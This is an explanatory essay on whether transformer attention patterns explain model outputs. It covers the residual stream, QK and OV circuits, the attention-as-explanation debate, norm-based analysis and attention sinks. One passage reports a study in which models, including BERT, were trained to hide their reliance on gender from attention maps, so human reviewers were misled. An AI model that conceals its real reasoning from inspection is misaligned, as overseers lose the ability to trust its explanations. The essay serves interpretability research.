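# When attention patterns explain a transformer's output and when steps are missing

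## What attention patterns show and where else a transformer computes

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns it into predictions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it. Its central operation, attention, lets the computation at one position in a text draw on other positions. Units called attention heads do this, each assigning a weight between 0 and 1 to every position it could draw on. All of a head's weights on one input make up its attention pattern, which researchers usually draw as a grid or as lines between words.

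Attention weights are only one of the quantities that a transformer computes between input and output, and drawings of attention patterns leave out most of the others. People have nevertheless read these drawings as explanations from the start. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention "could yield more interpretable models" and discussed example patterns in an appendix. If a model answers a question about a contract and one of its heads puts most of its weight on the termination clause, a reader can easily conclude that the clause produced the answer.

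Following one token through a model is the easiest way to see what attention patterns leave out. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". This prediction comes from the computation at the prompt's last token, the second "Aunt".

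### The residual stream

The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector, or list of numbers, that the model learned in training. In gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, each embedding has 2,880 entries, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

From then on, the vector at each position is a running total. Each component of the model computes something from the current total and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and every layer communicates through it. What one component adds stays available to all later components unless one of them cancels it.

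An attention map labels each position with its token, but halfway through the model, the vector at the position labelled "Sally" is the embedding of "Sally" plus everything earlier layers have added. By then, it could also carry the information that the previous word was "Aunt", or that the sentence is about a pleasant memory.

The components are arranged in layers, and gpt-oss-120b has 36. Each layer has an attention block, made of many heads, followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Before each block, the model rescales the vector to a standard size, a step called normalisation.

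### How a head sets its pattern

Take a single head at the final position, i, where the token is the second "Aunt". The head multiplies the residual stream vector x_i by a learned matrix W_Q, which gives a shorter vector called the query, q_i. It multiplies the vector x_j at each position j, up to and including i, by another learned matrix W_K, which gives that position's key, k_j. The dot product of query and key (multiply the entries in pairs, then add up) is large when the two vectors point the same way. The attention weight from i to j is then

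a_ij = softmax(q_i · k_j / √d)

where d is the number of entries in the query, and the softmax runs over all the positions j. The softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. Positions after i get a score of minus infinity, which makes their weight zero and stops the model from looking ahead. The division by √d keeps the scores in a workable range. Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that if the entries of q and k are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance d. They suspected that with long vectors the scores would grow so large that the softmax would saturate and training would receive almost no signal.

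Because of the softmax, each attention weight depends on the scores of all the positions. Suppose that four positions have scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0, which give weights of about 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02. If the second score alone rises from 2 to 4, the weight on the first position drops to about 0.48, although neither that position nor its match with the query has changed. Kamath and colleagues point out that explaining why a head attended to one position may require knowing why it did not attend to the others.

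A weight also doesn't show how good the match was. Subtracting 10 from all four scores leaves the pattern unchanged, so 0.83 can mean a strong match or merely the least bad of several poor ones. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Attention Sink in Transformers* that when no position is relevant, the sum-to-one rule still forces the head to distribute its full weight, and much of it often lands on uninformative tokens such as the marker that opens the text. Some newer designs relax the rule. Each head in gpt-oss-120b has a learned extra term in the softmax denominator, so its weights on actual tokens can add up to less than 1, and the head can in effect attend to nothing.

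Softmax attention is also no longer the only kind in use. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) survey sparse, linear and hybrid alternatives in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*. Some of these compress past tokens into a state from which no head can retrieve them one by one, but Tan, Shen and colleagues find that high-performing open models still retrieve tokens explicitly.

### What the head writes

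So far the head has only settled where to read. To move anything it needs two more learned matrices. It multiplies each vector x_j by W_V, which gives a value vector, takes the average of the value vectors weighted by the pattern, and multiplies the result by W_O to bring it back to the full width of the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the whole operation as a sum over positions:

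output at i = Σ_j a_ij (x_j W_V) W_O

The model adds this output to the vector at position i. The heads in a layer run in parallel, each with its own four matrices, and the model sums their outputs.

Each term in the formula multiplies the attention weight a_ij, a single number, by x_j W_V W_O, a vector with thousands of entries that holds the content. An attention map shows only the weights. Two heads could have identical patterns, with nearly all their weight on "Sally", while one makes the model more likely to say "Sally" and the other less likely.

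Elhage and colleagues introduced a standard way to analyze an attention head by dividing it into two circuits. The matrices W_Q and W_K affect the output only through their product, because the score for positions i and j is x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ divided by √d (the raised T means that rows and columns are swapped). This product is called the QK circuit, and it determines where the head attends. The matrices W_V and W_O also matter only as a product, called the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes from the positions it attends to.

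Elhage and colleagues show that the two circuits can be studied separately with a thought experiment in which one runs the model, records every attention pattern, then runs the model again with the patterns frozen at those values. In a simplified transformer that has attention but no MLPs, and leaving normalisation aside, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens because only matrix multiplication and addition remain. Freezing the patterns makes the content easy to trace, but it takes the patterns as given, so the analysis can't explain why a head attended where it did.

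The two circuits of a head can also read different information from the same position. The vector x_j enters the formula twice, once through the key and once through the value. A head might attend to "Sally" because the vector there encodes that the word is a relative's name, and then copy which name it is. The attention pattern would look the same if the head had found the position through another feature or copied something else from it.

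### MLPs and logits

After the heads have written their outputs, the layer's MLP takes over. At each position it computes

MLP(x) = g(x W_in) W_out

and adds the result to the stream. Here W_in spreads the vector over a larger set of units, called neurons, g is a simple nonlinear function applied to each neuron, and W_out brings the result back to the width of the stream. In the original transformer g replaced negative numbers with zero. Since an MLP works on one position at a time, nothing it does leaves a mark on the attention pattern of its own layer, though it can change what heads in later layers do.

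The nonlinearity makes it harder to trace an answer back to a head, because the effect of a head's output depends on what else is in the vector, most of which came from other components. Suppose a head's output raises a neuron's input by 2. If the input was −3, the neuron's output stays at zero and the head has no effect through that neuron. If the input was 0, the neuron's output rises by the full 2.

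MLPs also hold most of the parameters, two thirds of them in a standard transformer according to Elhage and colleagues. In gpt-oss-120b, they hold 114.71 billion of 116.83 billion parameters, while attention has 0.96 billion. The imbalance is smaller for any given token, because the model splits each MLP into 128 "experts" and uses only four of them per token. The experts used for one token still total about 3.6 billion parameters, nearly four times as many as attention has. Parameter counts don't measure how much the MLPs contributed to a particular answer, but they make it odd to assume that the MLPs contributed nothing.

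Once the last layer has added its outputs, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix, W_U. The result is one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary (201,088 tokens for gpt-oss). A last softmax turns logits into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, the logits are a sum too, as Ferrando and colleagues spell out:

logits = (embedding + Σ head outputs + Σ MLP outputs) W_U

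where every term is taken at the final position. This lets researchers ask how much each head or MLP added directly to the logit for "Sally". One complication is the normalisation step before the unembedding, which divides by a quantity that depends on the whole vector. The split into separate contributions is exact only if one holds that quantity fixed.

A logit means little on its own, because adding 5 to every logit changes none of the probabilities. Researchers therefore usually measure behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of a rival. If the logit for "Sally" is 2 higher than the logit for "Mary", the model gives "Sally" about 7.4 (e²) times the probability of "Mary", whatever the other logits are. A component that adds the same amount to both logits does not affect the choice between the two names.

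A component can affect the logits both directly and by changing the input to later components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that outputs add up in a shared stream, so any component can influence any later one, even many layers away. In the Aunt Sally prompt, an early head could affect the answer by adding to a later head's query, changing the key or value at another position, or activating a neuron, all without directly affecting the logit for "Sally".

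### The inference from pattern to output

Someone who explains an output by pointing to an attention pattern claims that the model answered Y because head H attended to token T. Kamath and colleagues give a version of this claim for their own prompt, that the model said "Sally" because it attended to the "Sally" token. They reject it as "not a useful explanation of the model's computation" because it does not explain why the model attended to that token and not to another.

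The inference matters to people who use explanations to decide whether to trust a model, because a model can attend to the right evidence and still compute its answer through steps that the attention map does not show.

An attention pattern shows only that, on a given input, head H at position i assigned position j a weight of, say, 0.83. Using that weight to explain why the model answered Y requires five premises.

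1. *A large weight means that much was moved.* The amount that a head moves from position j depends on the weight and also on the length of the vector x_j W_V W_O. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 moves less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5. Elhage and colleagues describe heads that use certain tokens as a resting place when they find no match, and the value vectors at those tokens are small.

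2. *What was moved is about the token at that position.* The head reads the residual stream at position j, which holds whatever earlier layers have put there. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, note that what matters at a position is sometimes the features active there (a feature is a direction in the model's activations that stands for some interpretable property) and not the token. Some designs make this kind of relay unavoidable. In gpt-oss-120b every other attention block can look back over only 128 tokens, so anything those heads pick up from further back must have reached a nearer position first.

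3. *The output depends on that movement.* A head may move a great deal of information about T that makes no difference to the answer. Suppose that "Sally" leads "Mary" by a logit difference of 6, and the head contributes 0.5 of it directly. Take away that 0.5, leave everything else as it was, and the model still prefers "Sally" by more than 200 to 1. An attention map records no such comparison. Researchers have to intervene to get one, by ablating the head (removing its effect) or by patching in a value from another run.

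4. *No important step is missing.* This covers both ends of the head's work. Upstream, something built the query and the keys that produced the pattern, and that something may be where the problem got solved. If a model picks option B in a multiple-choice question because a head attended to option B, whatever made B stand out to the head did the answering. The lack of tools for finding out why a model attends to a particular token is the starting point of *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. Downstream, MLPs and later heads may have turned the moved content into something quite different before it reached the logits.

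5. *The account holds on the other inputs it is claimed for.* A pattern comes from one run on one input. People who cite it usually want to say something wider, such as that the model answers questions of this kind by finding the relevant name. Luger and colleagues warn that what a head does across all kinds of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

The effect on the explanation depends on which of these premises is false. If the output did not depend on the movement, the explanation is false. If the head moved something other than information about T, the head may still have mattered, but the explanation gives the wrong reason. A missing step is harder to judge. "The model said 'Sally' because it attended to 'Sally'" could be true and still omit everything a reader wanted to know. Whether that disqualifies it depends on what one thinks an explanation has to do, which researchers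 have disputed at length. An explanation that fails on other inputs may still be good for the input it came from.

In the transformers with one attention layer and no MLPs that Elhage and colleagues analyse, the second premise holds by construction, and so does the fourth if one reports both the QK and OV circuits. The vector at position j is just the embedding of the token there, perhaps with some information about its place in the sequence, so whatever a head moves from that position is about that token. No earlier head or MLP shaped the query or the keys, and the head's output goes straight to the logits. One would still have to check how much the head moved and whether it outweighed the other heads and the embedding's own direct contribution, but both can be calculated from known matrices. Adding a second layer removes these guarantees, because its heads can read what the first layer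 wrote. In gpt-oss-120b, a head in the top layer reads a stream to which 2,240 heads and 35 MLPs in earlier layers have already added.

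## What it means for attention to explain an output

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's outputs. Much of the disagreement arises because they use "explain" to mean at least three different properties.

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model computed, and plausible if it convinces people, whether or not it is true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasoning that the model never carried out.

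Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people's ratings can't test faithfulness, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's computation wouldn't need the explanation. Checking whether users make better decisions doesn't test faithfulness either. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system, because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

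An explanation is exclusive if no very different explanation would account for the output equally well. An explanation can be faithful without being exclusive. If someone drove to work over the north bridge, saying so is a faithful explanation of how they got there, even if the south bridge would have been just as quick.

### The case against attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights are faithful. They worked mainly with a recurrent network called a BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network), which reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector h_t at each word t. A single attention layer then gives each word a weight a_t, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of the vectors:

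prediction = σ(θ · Σ_t a_t h_t)

Here θ holds learned parameters and σ turns the result into probabilities. For comparison, Jain and Wallace trained a simpler "averaging" model, in which h_t depends only on word t.

Their argument has four premises:

1. If attention weights explain a prediction faithfully, they should agree with other measures of how much each word mattered.
2. In BiLSTM models, they agree only weakly.
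3. If attention weights explain a prediction faithfully, very different weights should produce a different prediction.
4. In BiLSTM models, very different weights often produce the same prediction.

These are really two arguments, one from disagreement and one from alternatives. Either would support the conclusion in the paper's title.

For the argument from disagreement, Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other measures, the gradient and leave-one-out importance. The gradient is how fast the prediction changes as a word's input changes slightly, and leave-one-out importance is how much deleting the word changes the prediction. Jain and Wallace compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.40 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs and disagree on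 30%.

On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences labelled as positive or negative, the average correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.40 for the BiLSTM and 0.69 for the averaging model. For the BiLSTM, the correlation between attention and leave-one-out importance was about 0.34. When the task was to distinguish newsgroup posts about hockey from posts about baseball, the correlation between attention and gradients fell to about 0.1 for the BiLSTM but stayed near 0.65 for the averaging model.

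Part of this gap comes from how Jain and Wallace measured it. They computed the gradients with the attention weights held fixed, so in the averaging model the gradient for word t contains a_t as a factor, and words with large weights tend to have large gradients. But leave-one-out importance doesn't have this complication, and the averaging model's weights also agreed better with it, by about 0.375 on average.

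A more likely reason for the gap is that the BiLSTM mixes words together before the attention layer sees them. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) point out that classification tasks don't reward the network for keeping h_t, the vector at a word, close to that word. They tried adding training objectives that do, such as a penalty on the distance between h_t and the word's embedding. Without such an objective, an attention weight on the word "waste" applies to a vector that may hold information from anywhere in the text. The second premise of the inference from pattern to output, that the information a head moves from a position is about the token there, has the same problem.

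For the argument from alternatives, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model and its vectors h_t fixed and replaced only the attention weights. First they randomly shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. Then they searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while leaving the prediction almost unchanged.

This required two measures of distance. For predictions they used total variation distance (TVD), half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. With two possible answers, it is just the change in the probability of either one, so moving from 0.90 to 0.89 is a TVD of 0.01. That was the most they allowed in text classification. For attention weights they used Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each set of weights with the average of the two sets. It is zero for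 identical weights and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the two sets put weight on entirely different words. (The averaging model's correlation of 0.69 is an unrelated number.)

In one negative film review, the model's original attention weights emphasized the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasized "was" instead, and the model still scored the review 0.01, which means almost certainly negative. Shuffling the weights changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the answer.

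Jain and Wallace found many such cases across their datasets, often with a JSD close to the maximum. The main exception was recognising diabetes in hospital discharge summaries. When the model predicted diabetes, moving the attention weights did change its prediction. They suggest that a few words in these summaries are strong evidence of the diagnosis, and that the predicted probability drops when the model doesn't attend to them.

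### Whether one may swap the weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the argument from disagreement convincing and went after the argument from alternatives.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first objected that attention weights depend on the rest of the model. The model computes them with parameters it learned along with everything else, but Jain and Wallace chose weights independently of those parameters. They found a separate set of weights for each text without showing that any model would produce them. Reviews in the IMDb film dataset average 179 words, and a binary classifier reduces each one to a single number, so it isn't surprising that many sets of weights lead to the same result.

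They also objected to the assumption that an output has only one explanation. In their view, attention weights offer one explanation, and the existence of another doesn't make it false. I think this is right but incomplete.

The two bridges illustrate the same point, but that point only removes an objection. It gives no positive reason to believe that the attention weights are faithful.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests on BiLSTM classifiers. In the first, they retrained each model with every attention weight fixed at the same value. If the model does just as well, it doesn't need attention for the task, and its learned weights are a poor explanation of its output. On AG News, which involves separating business news from world news, the model had an F1 score of 0.960 with uniform weights and 0.964 with learned ones. (F1 combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share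 of its positive answers that are right. A perfect score is 1.) Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and dropped both news datasets from the later tests.

In the second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter measured how much attention weights vary by chance by training eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights hardly changed between models on SST but changed a great deal on diabetes summaries without the diagnosis, so it is less surprising that Jain and Wallace could find alternatives there. This result could also count against attention as an explanation. If retraining the same design gives quite different weights, one model's weights do little to explain why models of that design answer "no diabetes".

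The third test uses a diagnostic model, an MLP that processes each word without any information from its neighbours. The model is trained on the same task with fixed attention weights taken from elsewhere. These weights should help the model if they pick out informative words, but not if they are arbitrary.

The fourth test supplied some of those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete adversarial model to imitate the original's predictions while attending differently, by minimising

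TVD(predictions) − λ · KL(attention weights)

where KL is another measure of the difference between two distributions and λ sets how much the difference counts. Unlike Jain and Wallace's alternatives, these weights come from a single model that computes them for every text.

The table gives Wiegreffe and Pinter's F1 scores. The last three columns are for the diagnostic MLP.

| Dataset | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, uniform weights | MLP, uniform weights | MLP, BiLSTM's weights | MLP, adversary's weights |
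|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |

On IMDb, the diagnostic MLP scored 0.905 with the BiLSTM's weights and 0.700 with the adversary's, well below its score with uniform weights. Learned attention weights therefore carry information about which words matter for the task. The Anemia dataset is the exception. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the dataset being skewed, with a few words enough to predict the label, so the adversary could not move as far from the original weights.

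The IMDb adversary whose weights were useless to the MLP still did very well on its own, scoring 0.905, although its attention weights had an average JSD of 0.615 from the original weights. So a model can learn to make nearly the same predictions with a very different attention map. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this is a reason for caution for anyone looking for the one faithful account of a prediction.

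How much the adversary proves depends on whether two models can make the same predictions while reasoning differently. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption that they cannot. Under this assumption, two models with the same predictions and different attention maps would show that attention maps are unfaithful. But the assumption is doubtful, because two programs can sort a list by different methods and return the same list, and faithful accounts of the two programs would differ.

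For instance, the adversary could have learned to collect the sentiment of a whole review in the vector at "was" and read it from there. Its large weight on "was" would then correctly show where it read, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the word "was" mattered. This would also explain why the same weights did not help the MLP, whose vector at "was" represents only that word.

Attention maps can mislead people. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models, including the transformer BERT, to put almost no attention weight on chosen words while still relying on them. One model used gender to predict occupations, but people who saw its attention weights judged that gender had played no part.

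### Removing weights instead of replacing them

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether a classifier's decision depends on the positions with large attention weights, which replacing weights or training an adversary does not directly show. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier changed its answer. Their standard was less strict than Jain and Wallace's, since they asked only whether attention weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, not how those vectors related to the original words.

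Removing the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but the effect was often tiny, even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4. In the main recurrent model, neither removal changed the decision for 84.2% to 89.6% of texts, depending on the dataset. Redundancy explains some of this, since a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic. Serrano and Smith still found the result surprising, because this model usually spread its attention over ten sentences or fewer.

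They then removed weights one after another until the decision changed. If attention ranks the vectors well, removing the largest weights first should change the decision after few removals. Starting with the weights that had the largest gradients often took fewer. For every model that mixed words together before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In models that attended over all the words of a document, the decision often stayed the same after a large share of the weights had been removed, so it did not depend on just the few words that stand out on an attention map.

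The amount of mixing made a big difference here too. Decisions changed sooner in models that mixed each word only with its close neighbours, and much sooner in models with no mixing. Without mixing, attention was generally as good a guide as gradients, or better. Like Jain and Wallace's averaging model, Serrano and Smith's results suggest that attention weights are a reasonable guide when each vector is about its own word, and become a worse one as the vectors take in more context.

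Removing a weight is an imperfect test because rescaling also changes the other weights. If the removed weight was 0.5, all the others double. Christopher Grimsley and colleagues made a more general form of this objection in 2020. They argued that a causal explanation requires changing attention while everything else stays the same, which a neural network does not allow.

### Measuring the input words directly

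Someone who wants to know which words mattered could skip attention and use input attribution methods, also called saliency methods. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue that most people in the debate had this aim, usually on behalf of a developer who needs a faithful answer, and that these methods exist for this purpose. The methods follow the whole path from the input words to the output, whereas attention weights describe only one point on it.

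The simplest attribution methods use the gradient of the output with respect to each word's embedding. A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to an input, which is different from how much that input contributed. If the output is 3x + 100y, with x = 2 and y = 0, the output is far more sensitive to y, but all of it comes from x. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 6 for x and 0 for y, which matches their contributions.

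The gradient doesn't show an input's contribution when the output has levelled off. Suppose the output equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output isn't zero. The integrated gradients method averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as zero, to the actual input. Here the average is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives a contribution of 1, which equals the output. Other methods pass the output score backwards through the layers, or blank out one word at a time and record how much the output changes.

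Bastings and Filippova also list limits of these methods. Blanking out a word can produce an input unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may change the output. Some attribution methods have proved unreliable in tests. And a list of word scores is an explanation only in a narrow sense. For the model that answers a question about a contract, attribution might show that the termination clause mattered, but not what the model did with it.

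The methods also disagree with one another. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten et al., 2022) compared several recent ones with attention, using a BiLSTM and a small transformer. According to *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon et al., 2022), a review of the debate, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* found only slight agreement among the methods and concluded that agreement is a bad test of an explanation. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) notes that testing by agreement assumes one of the methods is already close to ideal.

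This weakens the one argument of Jain and Wallace's that Wiegreffe and Pinter had let stand, but doesn't refute it, because Jain and Wallace had found that gradients and leave-one-out importance generally agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention. It is also a problem for Bastings and Filippova, since a developer who replaces attention with attribution still has to choose an attribution method, and the choice will affect the answer.

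### From one attention layer to many

The recurrent classifiers in these experiments are now mostly of historical interest, and their numbers can't be used to draw precise conclusions about a model like gpt-oss-120b. Bibal and colleagues found few studies of attention as explanation in models with multiple heads. The ones they cite, on BERT and GPT-2, show that particular heads attend to particular grammatical relations or parts of speech. These findings describe what a head generally does, whereas the 2019 debate was about why a model gave a particular answer.

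Whether attention explains an output also depends on the task. Bibal and colleagues report that Shikhar Vashishth and others found that attention does little in tasks with a single input text, such as judging sentiment, but that changing the weights seriously harms performance in tasks with two texts, such as translation. Vashishth and colleagues also found that attention agrees with other measures of importance in the two-text tasks. Jain and Wallace's results fit this less well. When their BiLSTM answered questions about news articles, which is also a two-text task, the correlation between attention and gradients was only 0.20. Attention may therefore be necessary for a task even when its weights don't rank the words correctly by importance.

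Mixing is also a problem in transformers, because the earlier attention layers combine information from different tokens, as the recurrent network does in a BiLSTM. A transformer also has more routes by which information can bypass any one set of attention weights. Everything that Jain and Wallace's classifier used had to pass through its single attention layer, whereas each head in a transformer makes only one contribution among many.

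The finding that a model can do without attention does not apply to transformers in the same form. A BiLSTM can combine words before its attention layer, which is probably why uniform weights did so well on AG News. A standard transformer moves information between positions only through attention, so it needs its attention layers as a whole, even if it doesn't need a particular pattern in one of them.

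Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved a result of this kind for actual transformers. The transformers' task was to continue strings containing several types of brackets, where "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. To determine which closing bracket may come next, a model has to identify the most recent unmatched open bracket. A programmer would do this by adding each open bracket to a stack and removing it when its match appears. Earlier researchers had seen attention heads that put their weight on the last unmatched bracket, which resembles reading the top of a stack.

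Wen and colleagues studied transformers with two layers, in which the first layer gives each bracket a vector that depends only on its type and its depth of nesting. They proved that, under mild conditions, such a model can predict optimally at every length only if its second layer is balanced. Write s(q, k) for the attention score that bracket k receives when the head is at bracket q. Balance means that for any matching pair, and any two closing brackets q₁ and q₂,

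s(q₁, open) − s(q₁, close) = s(q₂, open) − s(q₂, close)

The softmax turns a fixed difference between scores into a fixed ratio between weights. The value vectors of the two brackets can then cancel, whatever position the head is reading from, so a completed pair adds nothing to the head's output. The task requires this because a completed pair doesn't affect what may come next.

To prove that balance is necessary, Wen and colleagues insert more and more copies of a matching pair of brackets into a string. If each pair left even a small trace, the traces would eventually outweigh the unclosed brackets.

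Balance is a weak requirement, and many patterns that look nothing like a stack satisfy it. Uniform attention satisfies it because all its scores are equal, so both differences are zero. The head then averages everything, completed pairs cancel, and a sufficiently large MLP computes the answer from what is left. The attention pattern alone does not show how the model matches brackets.

Similarly, trained transformers with at least 97% accuracy typically did not show stack-like patterns. Wen and colleagues improved performance on longer strings by adding a training penalty for imbalance.

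Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to swapped weights does not apply here, since each of these models computes its own pattern. The proof covers a toy task and a restricted design, but the restriction makes the result stronger in one respect, because a less restricted model has even more solutions available. Wen and colleagues criticize methods that look at one component in isolation, and say that their criticism does not contradict research that traces whole circuits.

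More recent work has largely moved from reading attention patterns to intervening on heads. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) conclude that attention maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, but that researchers must test these by ablating heads. They consider an explanation faithful if removing the components it identifies as important does proportionate damage and removing the others does almost none. They acknowledge that this standard can fail when heads are redundant. If two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, so both look unimportant until researchers remove them together.

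Jacovi and Goldberg had already proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, rather than asking whether an explanation is faithful. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a thorough search will always find an input on which it fails. They suggest asking how faithful a kind of explanation is for a given model and task, or for a group of similar inputs, and whether that is faithful enough for the intended use.

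## Attention weight compared with the information a head moves

People often read an attention map as a ranking of how much each position mattered to the head. This relies on the first two premises of the inference from pattern to output. A large weight must mean that the head moved a lot of information from that position, and that information must be about the token there. Researchers can test both premises inside a single head, before asking whether its output affected the answer.

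### Weight times vector

What a head moves from position j to position i is the weight a_ij multiplied by the transformed vector x_j W_V W_O. Suppose a head reads from three tokens:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of transformed vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Second | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| Third | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

On an attention map the first token stands out, but the second contributes nearly four times as much.

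Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed ranking positions by the length, or norm, of the contribution, a method they call norm-based analysis. Its effect on the ranking depends on how much the lengths vary. The researchers measured this variation in BERT, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on 992 Wikipedia sequences, each made of two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens long. In an average head, the standard deviation of the lengths was 22% of their mean, so the weight alone is a fair guide for many tokens. In the head with the most variation, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

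The large discrepancies were systematic. BERT's input has a separator token at the end of each paragraph. Kevin Clark and colleagues had found in 2019 that many heads give this token very large weights, although changing those weights did not affect the model's predictions of missing words. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's transformed vectors are short and tend to be shortest where the weights are largest, so the separator contributes little after the weights and vectors are multiplied. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. (It would be −1 if the two rankings were exact opposites.)

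Rarer words also tended to have longer vectors. The rank correlation with rarity was 0.75 for vector length but only 0.06 for attention weight. BERT apparently reduces the influence of common words like "the" by giving them shorter vectors, and an attention map doesn't show vector length.

Kobayashi and colleagues also used both measures to match German words with their English translations inside a translation model. Picking the German word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8% in the best layer, and picking the one with the largest contribution gave 25.0%. This is weaker evidence than the BERT results, because agreement with human annotators shows that a score is plausible but not that it is faithful. The result also depended on which English word was used. The error rates above are for the English word the model had just received as input. For the word it was about to output,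 the layer with the largest contributions had an error rate of 83.0%, compared with 62.9% for the average layer.

### The direction of a contribution

A vector's direction matters as well as its length, because the direction decides which answer the vector favours. Suppose the model is choosing between "Sally" and "Mary". The unembedding matrix contains a vector for each name. Leaving normalisation aside, a contribution raises the logit difference to the extent that it points along the difference between those vectors.

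In the example above, suppose the first token's vector is at right angles to this direction, so it has no direct effect on the choice. The second token's vector has length 2.0 but a component of only 0.1 along the direction, so it contributes 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015. The third token's vector points straight along the direction and contributes 0.05. The token with the smallest weight therefore has the largest direct effect on the choice between the names. If its vector pointed the opposite way, it would contribute −0.05 and favour "Mary".

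Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, use a signed score of this kind in UNPACK, a method for tracing a prediction back through the model. They object to unsigned scores because they make suppression look the same as promotion. One of their tests used prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Alice". The first mention of the repeated name kept strong positive credit, while the second lost its credit. This did not happen in control prompts with three different names. An attention map could not show this difference because attention weights are never negative.

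This kind of signed score measures only the direct effect on the logits. For indirect effects through later heads and MLPs, the basic form of UNPACK divides credit between positions by attention weight alone, so it still relies on the first premise.

### Attention sinks

BERT's separator is an early example of an attention sink, a position that receives a large share of the weight almost regardless of what the text says. In models that generate text from left to right, the sink is usually the first token, which is often a special marker that opens the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average weight on this marker was above 0.8 in 46% of heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model.

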